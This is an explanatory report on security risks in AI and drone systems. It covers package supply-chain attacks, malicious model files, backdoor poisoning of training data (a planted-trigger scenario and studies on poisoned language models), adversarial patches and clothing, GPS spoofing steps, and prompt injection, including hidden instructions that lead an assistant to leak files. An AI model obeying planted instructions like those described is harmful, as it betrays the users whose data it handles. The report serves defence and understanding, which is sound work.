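GitLab's entry lists the malware under "pytorch-lightning", but Costa found it only in the sister package "lightning". A security tool that matches entries by name could therefore check the wrong package.

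### What would have stopped these packages

PyPI recommends several precautions. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. A cooldown makes the installer ignore packages released in, for example, the last three days. Trusted Publishing replaces the long-lived token with a short-lived one that the project's build system obtains for each release. Each release can then carry an attestation, a signed record of the source code and build process that produced it.

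| Precaution | torchtriton | LiteLLM | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file made before the attack | Yes, but people use nightly builds to get new code | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day cooldown | Only for the first three days | Yes | Yes |
| Checking for an attestation | No use in 2022, when PyPI did not offer them | Only if earlier releases had carried one | Only if earlier releases had carried one |

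Cooldowns also delay repairs. Attackers began exploiting the Langflow flaw about 20 hours after the public notice, so a server that waited three days for the fix would have been exposed for most of that time. PyPI therefore advises exempting security updates from the cooldown. Cooldowns also work only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. Researchers who scan new uploads may find it, but in LiteLLM's case the malware was found by a developer who had installed the package immediately.

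With Trusted Publishing, the attackers would have had no long-lived token to steal. Costa checked seven of Lightning AI's packages and found that only one, torchmetrics, had an attestation. She doesn't claim that the attestation protected it, since five packages without one weren't compromised either. An attacker who took over the build system could probably still publish malware with a valid attestation.

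Drone software is exposed to the same kind of attack, and a poisoned update reached some of it in 2026 (see the section on drones).

### Why a model file can carry code

The company next downloads a trained model. Many model files use Python's pickle format, so opening one can run code that its maker put there. Smith and Ingram cite reports of more than 100 such malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and of others still appearing there a year later.

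Attackers can also put malicious code in models that don't use pickle. Keras, another library for building models, lets a developer store a small custom function inside the model as a "Lambda layer". Its makers added a safe mode that blocks such functions, but Smith and Ingram note that up-to-date versions can still load files in an older format without that protection. Some models also come with their own Python programs, which the popular Transformers library will run if the developer allows it.

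The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem because it holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, with no place for instructions. But it doesn't ensure that the weights themselves are sound, and it doesn't cover programs that accompany the model. Templates and configuration files are another gap. Arif, Lou and Zheng's *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes changing the output of 15 language and vision-language systems by altering only these files.

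Scanners search model files for instructions that a model shouldn't need, such as one to start another program. They can miss disguised instructions and flag harmless files. A warning on a model's web page does not protect people who load the model without visiting the page.

### Where 16,977 flagged models went

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, in 5,040 code repositories.

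One of them, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Other developers had trained 24 new models from it, and only four of those used safetensors. Another widely reused entry, YOLO11, had 100 models derived directly from it. It is an object detector of the kind a drone company might choose.

The researchers then examined how developers load the flagged models, excluding test files. They identified 553 places where the code matched the conditions for the reported weakness. In 533, the danger was code hidden in a file the program opens. Of these, 272 used functions that offered no safeguard, while the other 261 left out or switched off an available safeguard. In 48 places, developers had explicitly allowed the model's own programs to run. One project downloaded a flagged file and opened it with PyTorch's protection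 turned off. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin.

These counts probably overstate the danger. A scanner's flag doesn't prove that anyone planted an attack, and the model that appeared in the most places is a test file made by Hugging Face. The study also counts code that leaves out PyTorch's safety setting. PyTorch has turned that protection on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so some of this code is safe when run with an up-to-date version of PyTorch. However, the counts also leave out private company code, which a search for model names on GitHub misses.

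Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software packages, where automatic tools warn developers about known flaws and lock files pin the exact contents. Hugging Face lets developers request an exact revision of a model but doesn't require it. A developer who requests a model only by name gets the current file, much like the LiteLLM users who installed the newest version.

### How poisoned pictures create a backdoor

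Suppose a smuggler wants the company's drones to overlook his trucks. He chooses a mark that vehicles rarely carry, such as an orange square on the roof.

The attacker needs some altered pictures in the training data. He might add them to a public collection, or work for the firm that labels the pictures. Each one shows a truck with an orange square, but lacks the labeling box that should surround the truck.

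The training program then compares the model's output with the labels. When the model misses an ordinary truck, the program adjusts the weights to make a box more likely. When the model draws a box around a marked truck, the program adjusts them to make a box less likely. The program works correctly, but because the labels are bad, many rounds of this produce a model that draws boxes around trucks unless it detects an orange square.

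Next the company tests the model. Suppose 300 of the 100,000 pictures in the collection are altered. If the company tests on photographs from its own flights, no truck has an orange square and the score looks normal. If it instead sets aside 5,000 pictures from the collection, about 15 will show marked trucks. The labels have no boxes for those trucks either, so the test counts each missed truck as a correct answer.

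The smuggler now paints his roofs. His trucks disappear from the operator's screen, while every other vehicle still has a box.

Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 example of this kind of backdoor by Gu and colleagues, in which a model recognised a stop sign until someone added a yellow square, and then classified it as a speed limit sign. They also cite a 2023 result in which attackers planted a trigger by changing only the pictures' labels, so a dishonest labeller could be enough to create a backdoor.

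Attackers can also poison data to make a model worse overall, for example by mislabelling trucks at random. This is easier to notice because the model's test scores fall.

### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the training dataset grew. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because the number of poisoned examples needed would grow with the dataset.

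The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger word SUDO in angle brackets and then random words and word fragments. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times to check that the results weren't due to chance, for a total of 72 models.

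To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random its continuations were. Planting 100 poisoned documents in the training data did not work reliably, but planting 250 worked at every model size tested. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

Under the old assumption, an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the data would need roughly 150,000 documents for the largest model, instead of 250. One plausible explanation for the lower number is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

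However, the study tested only a narrow behaviour. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and making a model produce it may be much easier than making a model write insecure code when a certain word appears. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards, and the researchers caution that the pattern may not hold for bigger models or more complex behaviour. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

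The researchers also partly replicated the result at a later stage of training. They poisoned the fine-tuning of existing chat models so that the models would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in some tests. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, who usually train a model in several stages, but it doesn't show whether a particular backdoor is gone.

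The experiment used text, so it doesn't show how many examples the smuggler would need. A detector that must recognise a painted square from different heights and in different light may need more or fewer. The result does suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

### Why a backdoor is harder to find than malware

An analyst can read the instructions in malware. Costa, for example, found the files added to the malicious Lightning package by comparing it with the clean one. A backdoor in a model is harder to find this way because it is spread over the model's weights. Most of the weights will differ between two versions of the detector, but ordinary training also changes most of them.

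Running the model doesn't help much either, unless the tester happens to use the trigger. A five-by-five patch of black or white squares has about 33 million possible patterns. Triggers can also vary in colour, size and position, and they don't have to be patches. Detection programs improve on guessing by using the model's weights to search for small changes to the input that make the model go wrong. They can find simple triggers, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

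In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing with inputs will reveal. This attacker controls the whole training process, so the result matters most to a customer who buys a finished model.

Defenders have a better chance of finding the sabotage in the training data. The company could run a second detector, trained on pictures from elsewhere, over its collection and have people inspect every picture where that detector finds a truck but the label has none. If 1% of the labels missed a truck by mistake, the reviewers would look at about 1,300 pictures, 300 of them with an orange square, and would soon notice the pattern. The method works less well if the second detector learned from the same poisoned pictures,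 or if the trigger is something people overlook.

### What records of origin can do

A digital signature on a model file proves that the holder of a particular key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. A drone that checked the signature before loading the file would detect that someone had swapped the company's model for another. But if the company had trained the model on the smuggler's pictures, it would be signing a model that already had the backdoor.

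Records of how a file was made are more informative. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared 20 releases on PyPI with each version's source code and confirmed that they matched. The same comparison would have exposed versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which had no matching source. Developers can't easily check a model this way because they would need the training data and program, and repeating the training could cost millions of dollars for a large model and might not produce identical weights.

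A useful record of training data lists who supplied each picture, who labelled it, and a hash of the picture and label together. The hash would reveal any later change, and the names help with labels that were wrong from the start, which the hash would miss. Once a reviewer spots the orange squares, the company can look up who supplied those pictures, remove everything from the same source, and train again. Without names, it would have to search the whole collection by eye or discard it. A language model's developer would find sources harder to trace, because much of the training text comes from web pages whose writers nobody can identify.

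## Which weaknesses come from learning itself?

Someone on the ground can make a drone's detector miss a truck by changing how the truck looks, even if the drone company's software packages are clean, nobody has poisoned its training pictures, and no intruder has reached the aircraft's computer. This is an adversarial input, meaning an input altered to make an intact model give a wrong result.

### Why tiny changes add up

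A very simple truck detector multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels in a small picture by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "truck". Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the weights average 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. Suppose one picture of a truck scores 4.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.001 on average, so changing 10,000 pixels lowers it by 10, from 4 to −6, and the detector reports no truck. A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels that most screens show, so nobody would notice it.

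Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half the individual changes raise it and half lower it. If every weight is 0.1 in size, the typical net effect is about 0.1, a hundred times less than the attacker's. So a detector can work with a grainy camera and still fail against a deliberate change no larger than the grain.

Real detectors are deep networks, which multiply and add in many layers and apply a simple rule between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If a change to the picture is too small to alter which numbers the rule replaces, such a network responds exactly linearly, and the arithmetic above holds. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with showing that attacks exploit this near-linearity. But a deep network's effective weights differ from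 picture to picture, so the attacker has to calculate them for each one. Larger changes also alter the effective weights along the way, so attackers often take many small steps and recalculate after each.

Linearity explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why the changes that matter mean nothing to a person. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, offers one answer. A model learns whatever patterns of colour and shape go with the label in its training pictures, and it has no other knowledge of what a stop sign is. An attacker can invent endless variations that don't appear in the finite set of training pictures.

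### From the computer file to the street

To change every pixel, an attacker needs access to the picture after the camera has taken it, and with that access could usually just replace the detector's output. RAND, a US research organisation, says an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise into a remote sensor. It traces the practical alternative, a physical sticker, to 2017, when T. B. Brown and colleagues showed that a large enough colourful sticker could fool an image classifier.

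A sticker, or patch, covers few pixels but can change each of them a lot. In the linear example, turning 200 mid-grey pixels black or white changes each by 0.5. With weights of 0.1, this patch also moves the score by 10, although it covers only 2% of the picture.

To design a patch, an attacker keeps the detector fixed and adjusts the pattern until it fools the detector in many simulated positions, sizes, angles and lighting conditions. The printed pattern must also work despite the printer's limited range of colours and the camera's limited resolution. A high-definition camera with a 60-degree field of view has about 33 pixels for each metre of a scene 50 metres away, so a shirt front half a metre wide is about 17 pixels across, too few to show fine detail.

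Early demonstrations took place on roads. According to a 2022 article reprinted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), researchers from the Chinese company Tencent put inconspicuous stickers on a road and made a Tesla's autopilot change into the oncoming lane. Researchers at the security company McAfee put stickers on speed limit signs and made a car accelerate to 85 miles an hour in a 35 zone. These tests show only that the attack can work.

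Attacks have worked less well in less controlled tests. *APRICOT*, published in 2020, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles. Keeping the patches working in these uncontrolled settings proved very hard, though some produced the false detections they were designed for. The most important result for drones comes from CSET's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, which tested printed patches in a desert against detectors trained on aerial and satellite pictures. The attacks were far harder to carry out than in earlier tests, and the researchers suggest that people may have overstated the real-world threat.

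Kalidasu and Ganapathy's test is more favourable to the attacker. They designed a printed rim that fits behind a car's number plate and leaves the plate uncovered. The attack cost less than $100 and used an open-source plate reader, 240 training photographs and code written entirely by AI assistants. They photographed the plate with a phone from about 1.5 to 15 metres away in full sun, at dusk and at night, with and without a flash. In sunlight they also used a camera drone hovering 1 to 10 metres away.

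Under the best conditions, the rim cut the plate reader's accuracy by 60%. A second version, designed to make the reader report a particular false number, succeeded 18% of the time. The false number differed from the real one in only two characters, which makes the task easier. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the reader's weights, and they built the rim for one plate on one car.

A 60% cut is less useful to a driver who passes several cameras. Suppose cameras read every plate correctly without the rim and 40% of plates with it. If each camera's result were independent, a car passing five cameras would have only an 8% chance of escaping all of them. Cameras running the same software tend to fail together, so the true chance would be higher, but hiding a whole journey would still take a much better pattern than spoiling a single reading.

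Some attackers don't need to know anything about the model. Comiter gives the example of the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up in England in 1944, which German analysts mistook for a real army in aerial photographs. A good decoy like this fools both people and detectors, so the weakness doesn't come from learning, and better training wouldn't entirely remove it.

### The noRecognition project

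In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, presented patterns meant to hide people and cars from surveillance software. In his project, noRecognition, a program generates a pattern, runs detectors on simulated pictures that include it, and alters the pattern if they still find the target. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports a total of 31.7 million digital tests.

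The street test took place on 7 August in Las Vegas, during the DEF CON hacking conference. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) describes how Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a live camera from Flock, a company that supplies plate readers to US police departments. The camera recorded the car, but its software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

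The simulated results are weaker than this success suggests. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the best result against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 tests (61.7%), with full access to the detector's weights. The project claims 90% against YOLOv5, a common open-source detector. Cluley reports that Swearingen claims to have beaten all 11 models tested, but Swearingen told Fast Company that he had beaten them one at a time and was still looking for a single pattern that worked on many.

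*DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the amateur-radio blog hamradio.my, describes some sensible precautions. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, because covering someone's body can confuse a detector whatever the print. It also tests patterns on people whose pictures weren't used to design them. However, the street test doesn't confirm the 61.7% figure. The test used a car, but the post describes the figure as a result for clothing and the detector taken from the camera as a person detector.

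A single drive past one camera is weak evidence, because a pattern that worked half the time would have a 50% chance of passing such a test. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the project has published no raw logs or complete video of the test, and that nobody has audited it independently.

Evading a detector is harder on video than in the simulated tests because the clothing must work in every frame. If the detector had an independent 61.7% chance of missing a person in each of ten frames, it would miss them in all ten only 0.8% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real figure lies between 0.8% and 61.7%. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) optimises tops, trousers and hats over whole walking sequences. The paper reports that the printed clothes still worked when people moved and the light changed, which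 suggests that designers can narrow the gap between simulated and real-world results.

*The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition's clothes by 4 September. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier worries that such products are mostly "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting anyone. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reported that advocates had approached several of its authors wanting to use such techniques in high-risk situations, although researchers had not tested them on a representative range of people. A protester who trusts a shirt that doesn't work may take risks he would otherwise avoid. Even a shirt that hides his body from a person detector may not stop another program from recognising his face.

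### Instructions hidden in text and pictures

Systems built on language models have a different weakness, usually called prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. Training makes it likely to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only process.

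Suppose a city's purchasing office uses an AI assistant to summarise bids for new street cameras. One supplier adds an instruction to rank its bid first, in white text on a white background. The official cannot see it, but the program that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else. If the model also accepts pictures, the supplier could put the instruction in a photograph, or alter the photograph's pixels to similar effect without showing any words.

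The damage depends on what the system can do. A misleading summary may only waste time, but an assistant that can search files and send messages could leak secrets. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed such a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in its Copilot office assistant. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to disclose information from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything.

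A filter that blocks suspicious text is hard to make reliable, because ordinary documents are full of instructions, such as "please send the signed form to accounts", and the filter has to tell from the context which ones are hostile. An attacker can also rephrase an instruction, translate it, or spread it over several files. The filter is often a learned model too, with the same kinds of weaknesses. If it stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 300 variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, an office that receives 100,000 of them loses 1,000, and staff will want to turn the filter off.

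According to rawveg, Swearingen calls a camera "just a parser", a program that turns raw input into structured data, and explains his patterns by comparing them to database injection, the kind of flaw that LiteLLM had. The comparison works for the attack but not for the fix, because a language model has to combine the instruction and the document to do its job, so its designers can't keep the two apart as database programmers do.

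Designers can limit what an attacker achieves with a successful injection. An assistant that reads mail from strangers might be unable to send anything until a person approves it. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection may succeed, because current mitigations don't stop every technique. Requiring approval makes assistants less convenient, since people buy them largely to avoid approving every step.

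### Can anyone fix these weaknesses?

Comiter's Belfer Center report holds that attacks on AI differ from ordinary hacking because they exploit inherent limits of the algorithms that "currently cannot be fixed". The 2022 article that CSET reprinted describes AI as vulnerable to hacking like all software, and more so than most because of the way developers have to train it. It adds that an attacker can succeed even without access to the network the AI runs on. The two views are compatible, but Comiter's suggests that patching won't solve the problem, while the article's implies that a defender has to patch the software and also address weaknesses in the model.

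The argument for Comiter's view is that a trained model can't be fixed the way ordinary code can. A programmer can repair a memory error because she can state a rule, such as never writing beyond the reserved space, and check the code against it. Nobody can write down a rule for which arrangements of pixels are trucks. That is why engineers use learning, and it leaves them with only more examples to check the trained model against.

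Makers can still train a system to resist a particular pattern. In adversarial training, they generate altered pictures and train the model on them with the correct labels. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train on them. But Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also protects best against the kinds of change the trainer anticipated, so a new pattern may still work.

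Defenders can sometimes protect a model against small changes to a picture. One method runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. For some pictures, this gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, so it is a little too strong to say that the weakness cannot be fixed. But a painted roof is usually far too large a change for such a guarantee to cover.

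A second sensor also makes an attack harder. A printed shirt doesn't hide body heat, so a thermal camera might find a person whom an ordinary camera misses. However, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, describes clothing designed to evade detectors that combine the two. The targeted detectors merge both images in one model, so the attacker has only that model to optimise against. Two separate detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, should be harder to fool together, but the operator would have to deal with false alarms from both.

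People can catch the software's false alerts much more easily than its misses. When a plate reader reports a stolen car, an officer can look at the photograph and read the plate. This check would expose Kalidasu and Ganapathy's false numbers, because their rim leaves the real plate visible. But police don't always check, and Cluley notes that officers have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after wrong matches. When the software misses a car, no alert prompts anyone to look, even though the recording shows an oddly painted Yaris. To find misses, people would have to watch the video themselves, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

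The tests of 2025 and 2026 therefore support Comiter's main point that people can still design patterns that defeat modern detectors, seven years after his report. They support him much less on how easy this is. He imagined someone crippling a large city's transport system with a $1.50 roll of tape, but the recent attacks needed the detector's weights, careful printing and good conditions, and often failed even then. New flaws also keep appearing in ordinary software, as the record of Langflow and LiteLLM shows, so the difference he draws between software and AI is partly one of degree. A patch fixes a software flaw almost completely with little effort, while retraining fixes a model's flaw only partly and takes more effort.

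The CSET article's claim that an attacker doesn't need network access also holds up, since using a sticker or a printed rim doesn't require touching a computer. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET whom the article quotes, believes that real attackers have already used these or other methods against AI, based on conversations in which engineers gave him "a nod and a wink". That is hearsay, but evidence might be missing because the attacks are hard to detect. Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency said in January 2022 that research on detecting them was far less mature than research on carrying them out.

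### Fooling the model or breaking into the computer

Which method an attacker would choose depends mainly on what he can reach and what he wants at the end.

| Attacker | Easier method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who wants to avoid one plate reader | A printed pattern | He controls his car but has no access to the police network |
| A burglar facing a shop camera with an unpatched flaw and an open internet connection | Breaking in | A pattern leaves the recording intact, while an intruder may be able to delete it |
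| An army hiding vehicles from drones of unknown make | Nets, decoys or jamming | It doesn't know which model to design a pattern against |
| A supplier whose bid an AI assistant will summarise | Hidden instructions | The office feeds the bid to the assistant itself |
| A thief who wants data or money | Breaking in | A detector that misses a truck gives him neither |

A software exploit can work from another continent on every unpatched copy of a product in one night, while a pattern made to fool a model works only where somebody has put it. But the pattern leaves no record in the system's logs of a login or a changed file, so an investigator may take the failure for an ordinary mistake.

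The two methods can also be combined. According to rawveg, Swearingen extracted one of his detectors from camera hardware. If every camera of that type uses the same weights, someone who buys, steals or breaks into one can use it to design patterns against all the others.

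## How can a drone be hacked?

A printed pattern affects only the images from a drone's camera. To steal video or take control of a drone or a whole fleet, an attacker has to gain access to one of the drone's links or computers. Janes, a defence publisher, says weak communications links, insecure supply chains and poorly protected firmware can let attackers hijack drones, install malware and steal data.

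An attacker could use any of these against the camera drone from the first section. They could also attack it through the satellite signals that give its position or the server that sends its updates.

### The command link

An attacker needs a transmitter within radio range, or access to a network that carries the commands, to interfere with a drone's command link. If the drone doesn't check who sent a command, the attacker can fly it. Even if it does, the attacker can try to jam the link with noise.

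In December 2013, the American security researcher Samy Kamkar demonstrated SkyJack, a project that took control of other people's drones. Its target was the Parrot AR.Drone, a popular toy that created an open Wi-Fi network so its owner could fly it from a phone. Kamkar mounted a small computer on his own drone, with software that searched for nearby Parrot drones, cut the owner's connection and connected in the owner's place. This worked because the Parrot did not check who was flying it. The method was limited to one family of toys and to the short range of Wi-Fi.

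More serious drones can also be left unprotected. Many drones exchange messages in a format called MAVLink, including those that run PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In 2026 the aviation security company CYVIATION reported that PX4 left this channel unprotected by default. CISA issued an advisory, and the flaw (CVE-2026-1579) received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

VPN Central's *Critical PX4 autopilot flaw could let attackers send shell commands to drones* explains that an attacker who already has access to a drone's MAVLink connection may be able to run commands on its flight computer if the owner hasn't turned on message signing. This is a more careful description than CYVIATION's headline about "hacker takeovers". The flaw's severity score doesn't reflect how many owners have turned on message signing.

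When signing is on, the sender adds a short code to each message, computed from the message, the time and a secret key that the drone and the ground station share. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The code is 48 bits long, so a guess has about one chance in 281 trillion of being right. An attacker sending 1,000 guesses a second would need almost 9,000 years to send that many. Including the time in the calculation stops an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. Signing doesn't hide the messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them unless the owner also encrypts the link.

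Neither signing nor encryption stops jamming. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so if the operator is 2 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 16 times stronger at the drone. Many links therefore hop rapidly among channels in an order that only the two ends know. A jammer who doesn't know the order has to spread power across all the channels. With 50 channels, the jamming signal in this example would have about a third of the operator's strength on each one, and the link may well survive.

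Attackers can also exploit safety features. If a machine has a radio switch that stops it in an emergency, anyone who can imitate the switch's signal can stop the machine too. The signal therefore needs the same protection as the steering commands.

### The video link

If a drone's video isn't encrypted, anyone with a suitable receiver in the right place can watch it. The attacker transmits nothing, so neither the drone nor its operator can detect him. He learns what the operator is looking at and can warn the people being watched.

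In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had recorded video from American Predator drones. They used SkyGrabber, a $26 program made for capturing films and other files from satellite broadcasts. US forces had found drone footage on a captured militant's laptop in 2008. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft or interfered with a flight. SkyGrabber only receives data, so it can't send commands to a drone.

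According to the same report, the Pentagon had known about the unencrypted video since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to use it. Adding encryption also meant changing the receivers for everyone on the ground who needed the video. Newer drones can encrypt video with little delay, but it is harder to give the right people the key and replace it when somebody loses a receiver.

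A jammer can also target the drone's video signal instead of its command signal. An operator who relies on the camera to fly then can't see where to steer, even though the drone still responds to commands.

### How jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation work

A navigation satellite, about 20,000 kilometres up, broadcasts its position and the exact time. The signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver can use the delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its cheap clock.

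Satellite navigation signals are extremely faint when they reach a drone. A one-watt transmitter a kilometre away, with a simple antenna and a clear line of sight, would produce a signal more than a million times stronger at the receiver. Receivers can pick out the satellites through a good deal of noise, but not that much. A jammer therefore transmits noise on the satellites' frequency, so the receiver loses them and the flight controller no longer gets a position from it. The drone then falls back on its other sensors or follows an emergency rule, such as landing. Jamming gives the attacker no control over where the drone goes, and the operator usually notices quickly.

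Spoofing is subtler:

1. The attacker generates imitations of the signals from the satellites in view. He can do this for civilian signals because their format is public.
2. He lines up the imitations with the real signals at the drone's position. The calculated position stays correct, so nothing looks wrong.
3. He makes the imitations slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver starts to track them.
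4. He gradually changes their timing, and the calculated position drifts away from the true one.
5. The flight controller corrects for a drift that never happened. If the false position is 10 metres east of the route, the drone flies 10 metres west, and the operator's map shows it exactly on course.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to mislead a small unmanned helicopter in June 2012. After a rehearsal in the university's football stadium, they demonstrated the attack for the US Department of Homeland Security at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The helicopter hovered under satellite guidance while their transmitter stood on a hilltop about 600 metres away. The false signals made the receiver report that the helicopter was climbing, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to prevent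 a crash.

The demonstration showed that a university team could move a real aircraft without touching its software or command link, but the conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the aircraft and its location, it used civilian signals, and nobody was trying to stop them. Spoofing a fast drone is considerably harder when the attacker doesn't know its type and has to track its position.

Spoofing equipment has since become cheaper. QuantNest Radar, a news aggregator and so a weak source, puts the cost of basic hardware at under $500. It also reports that civilian satellite signals are unencrypted by default, while military drones use an encrypted signal. Without the key, an attacker can't compute that signal in advance, but could still jam it or record and rebroadcast it. Europe's Galileo system has begun to authenticate its civilian navigation messages, which lets suitable receivers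 reject forged ones.

The drone's motion sensors offer another check, because they register no movement when the satellite position jumps. But the error in the position calculated from them grows with the square of the time, so an accelerometer that is off by 0.02 metres per second squared gives an error of 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute. A flight controller can easily catch a sudden jump, but a spoofer can hide a slow drift inside the sensors' own error. A camera that tracks the ground is a better check, as long as the ground is visible and has enough features.

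### The American drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. The two governments gave incompatible accounts of how Iran got it.

An Iranian engineer who claimed to be working on the aircraft gave the *Christian Science Monitor* a detailed account that month. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, forcing it onto autopilot, and had then sent false satellite signals that made it land in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

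American officials said operators had lost control of the aircraft because of a malfunction, and that they had no indication that hostile action brought it down. President Obama asked Iran to return it, but Iran refused.

The Texas demonstration six months later makes the Iranian account more physically plausible, but it used a civilian receiver. An aircraft like the RQ-170 would probably have encrypted satellite navigation and good motion sensors, which would have made the attack much harder. The nearly intact airframe counts somewhat against the American account, since a drone that fails tends to break up on landing, though a gliding aircraft can land gently by luck. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, and no independent investigator has published flight records. The case is weak evidence that anyone has captured a military drone by spoofing.

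### The flight controller's firmware

The flight controller reads the motion sensors hundreds of times a second and sets the speed of each motor. To change its firmware, an attacker needs some time alone with the aircraft, a flaw that can be exploited over the radio, or control of the files the owner downloads. An attacker who succeeds controls the aircraft and can make it ignore commands under certain conditions or report a false position. The change survives a restart.

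PX4 had a radio flaw in versions before 1.17.0-rc2. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32709*, anyone who could exchange MAVLink messages with the drone could read, change or delete files on the flight controller without logging in. On Linux computers, the function that should have checked where files could be written approved every request.

The main defence is signed firmware. A small start-up program installed at the factory refuses to load any firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Not every controller enforces this, because many hobbyists and companies want to install their own versions of open-source firmware.

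Shared firmware also spreads flaws widely. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, is popular with hobbyists. It also flew the drones in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russia's long-range bombers, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

An accidental bug shows how a flaw in ArduPilot reaches its users. Skybrush (2026), which makes software for drone light shows, warned its customers not to fly shows that ran past midnight UTC between Saturday and Sunday until they had updated. The GPS week turns over within seconds of that moment, which may be the cause. The bug was in the latest stable version of ArduCopter, ArduPilot's program for multi-rotor drones. Its developers had already written a fix, but the stable version available on 20 January still lacked it. Skybrush wrote its own workaround on 9 December and included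 it in a stable release in January. Every show company with the affected firmware had to change its schedule or update its drones.

### The onboard computer that runs the model

The detector usually runs on a separate, more powerful computer. The Vector AI, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems, carries two Nvidia Jetson Orin processors for recognising objects, tracking targets and navigating without satellites, according to Sacra's investor research report *Quantum Systems monetizing autonomy upgrades*.

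The computer that runs a drone's AI has an operating system, video decoders and AI libraries, so it has the same kinds of flaws as a server. An attacker could reach it through the radio link, a maintenance port or an infected update. The attacker could then delete objects from the detector's output, copy the model or read the stored video.

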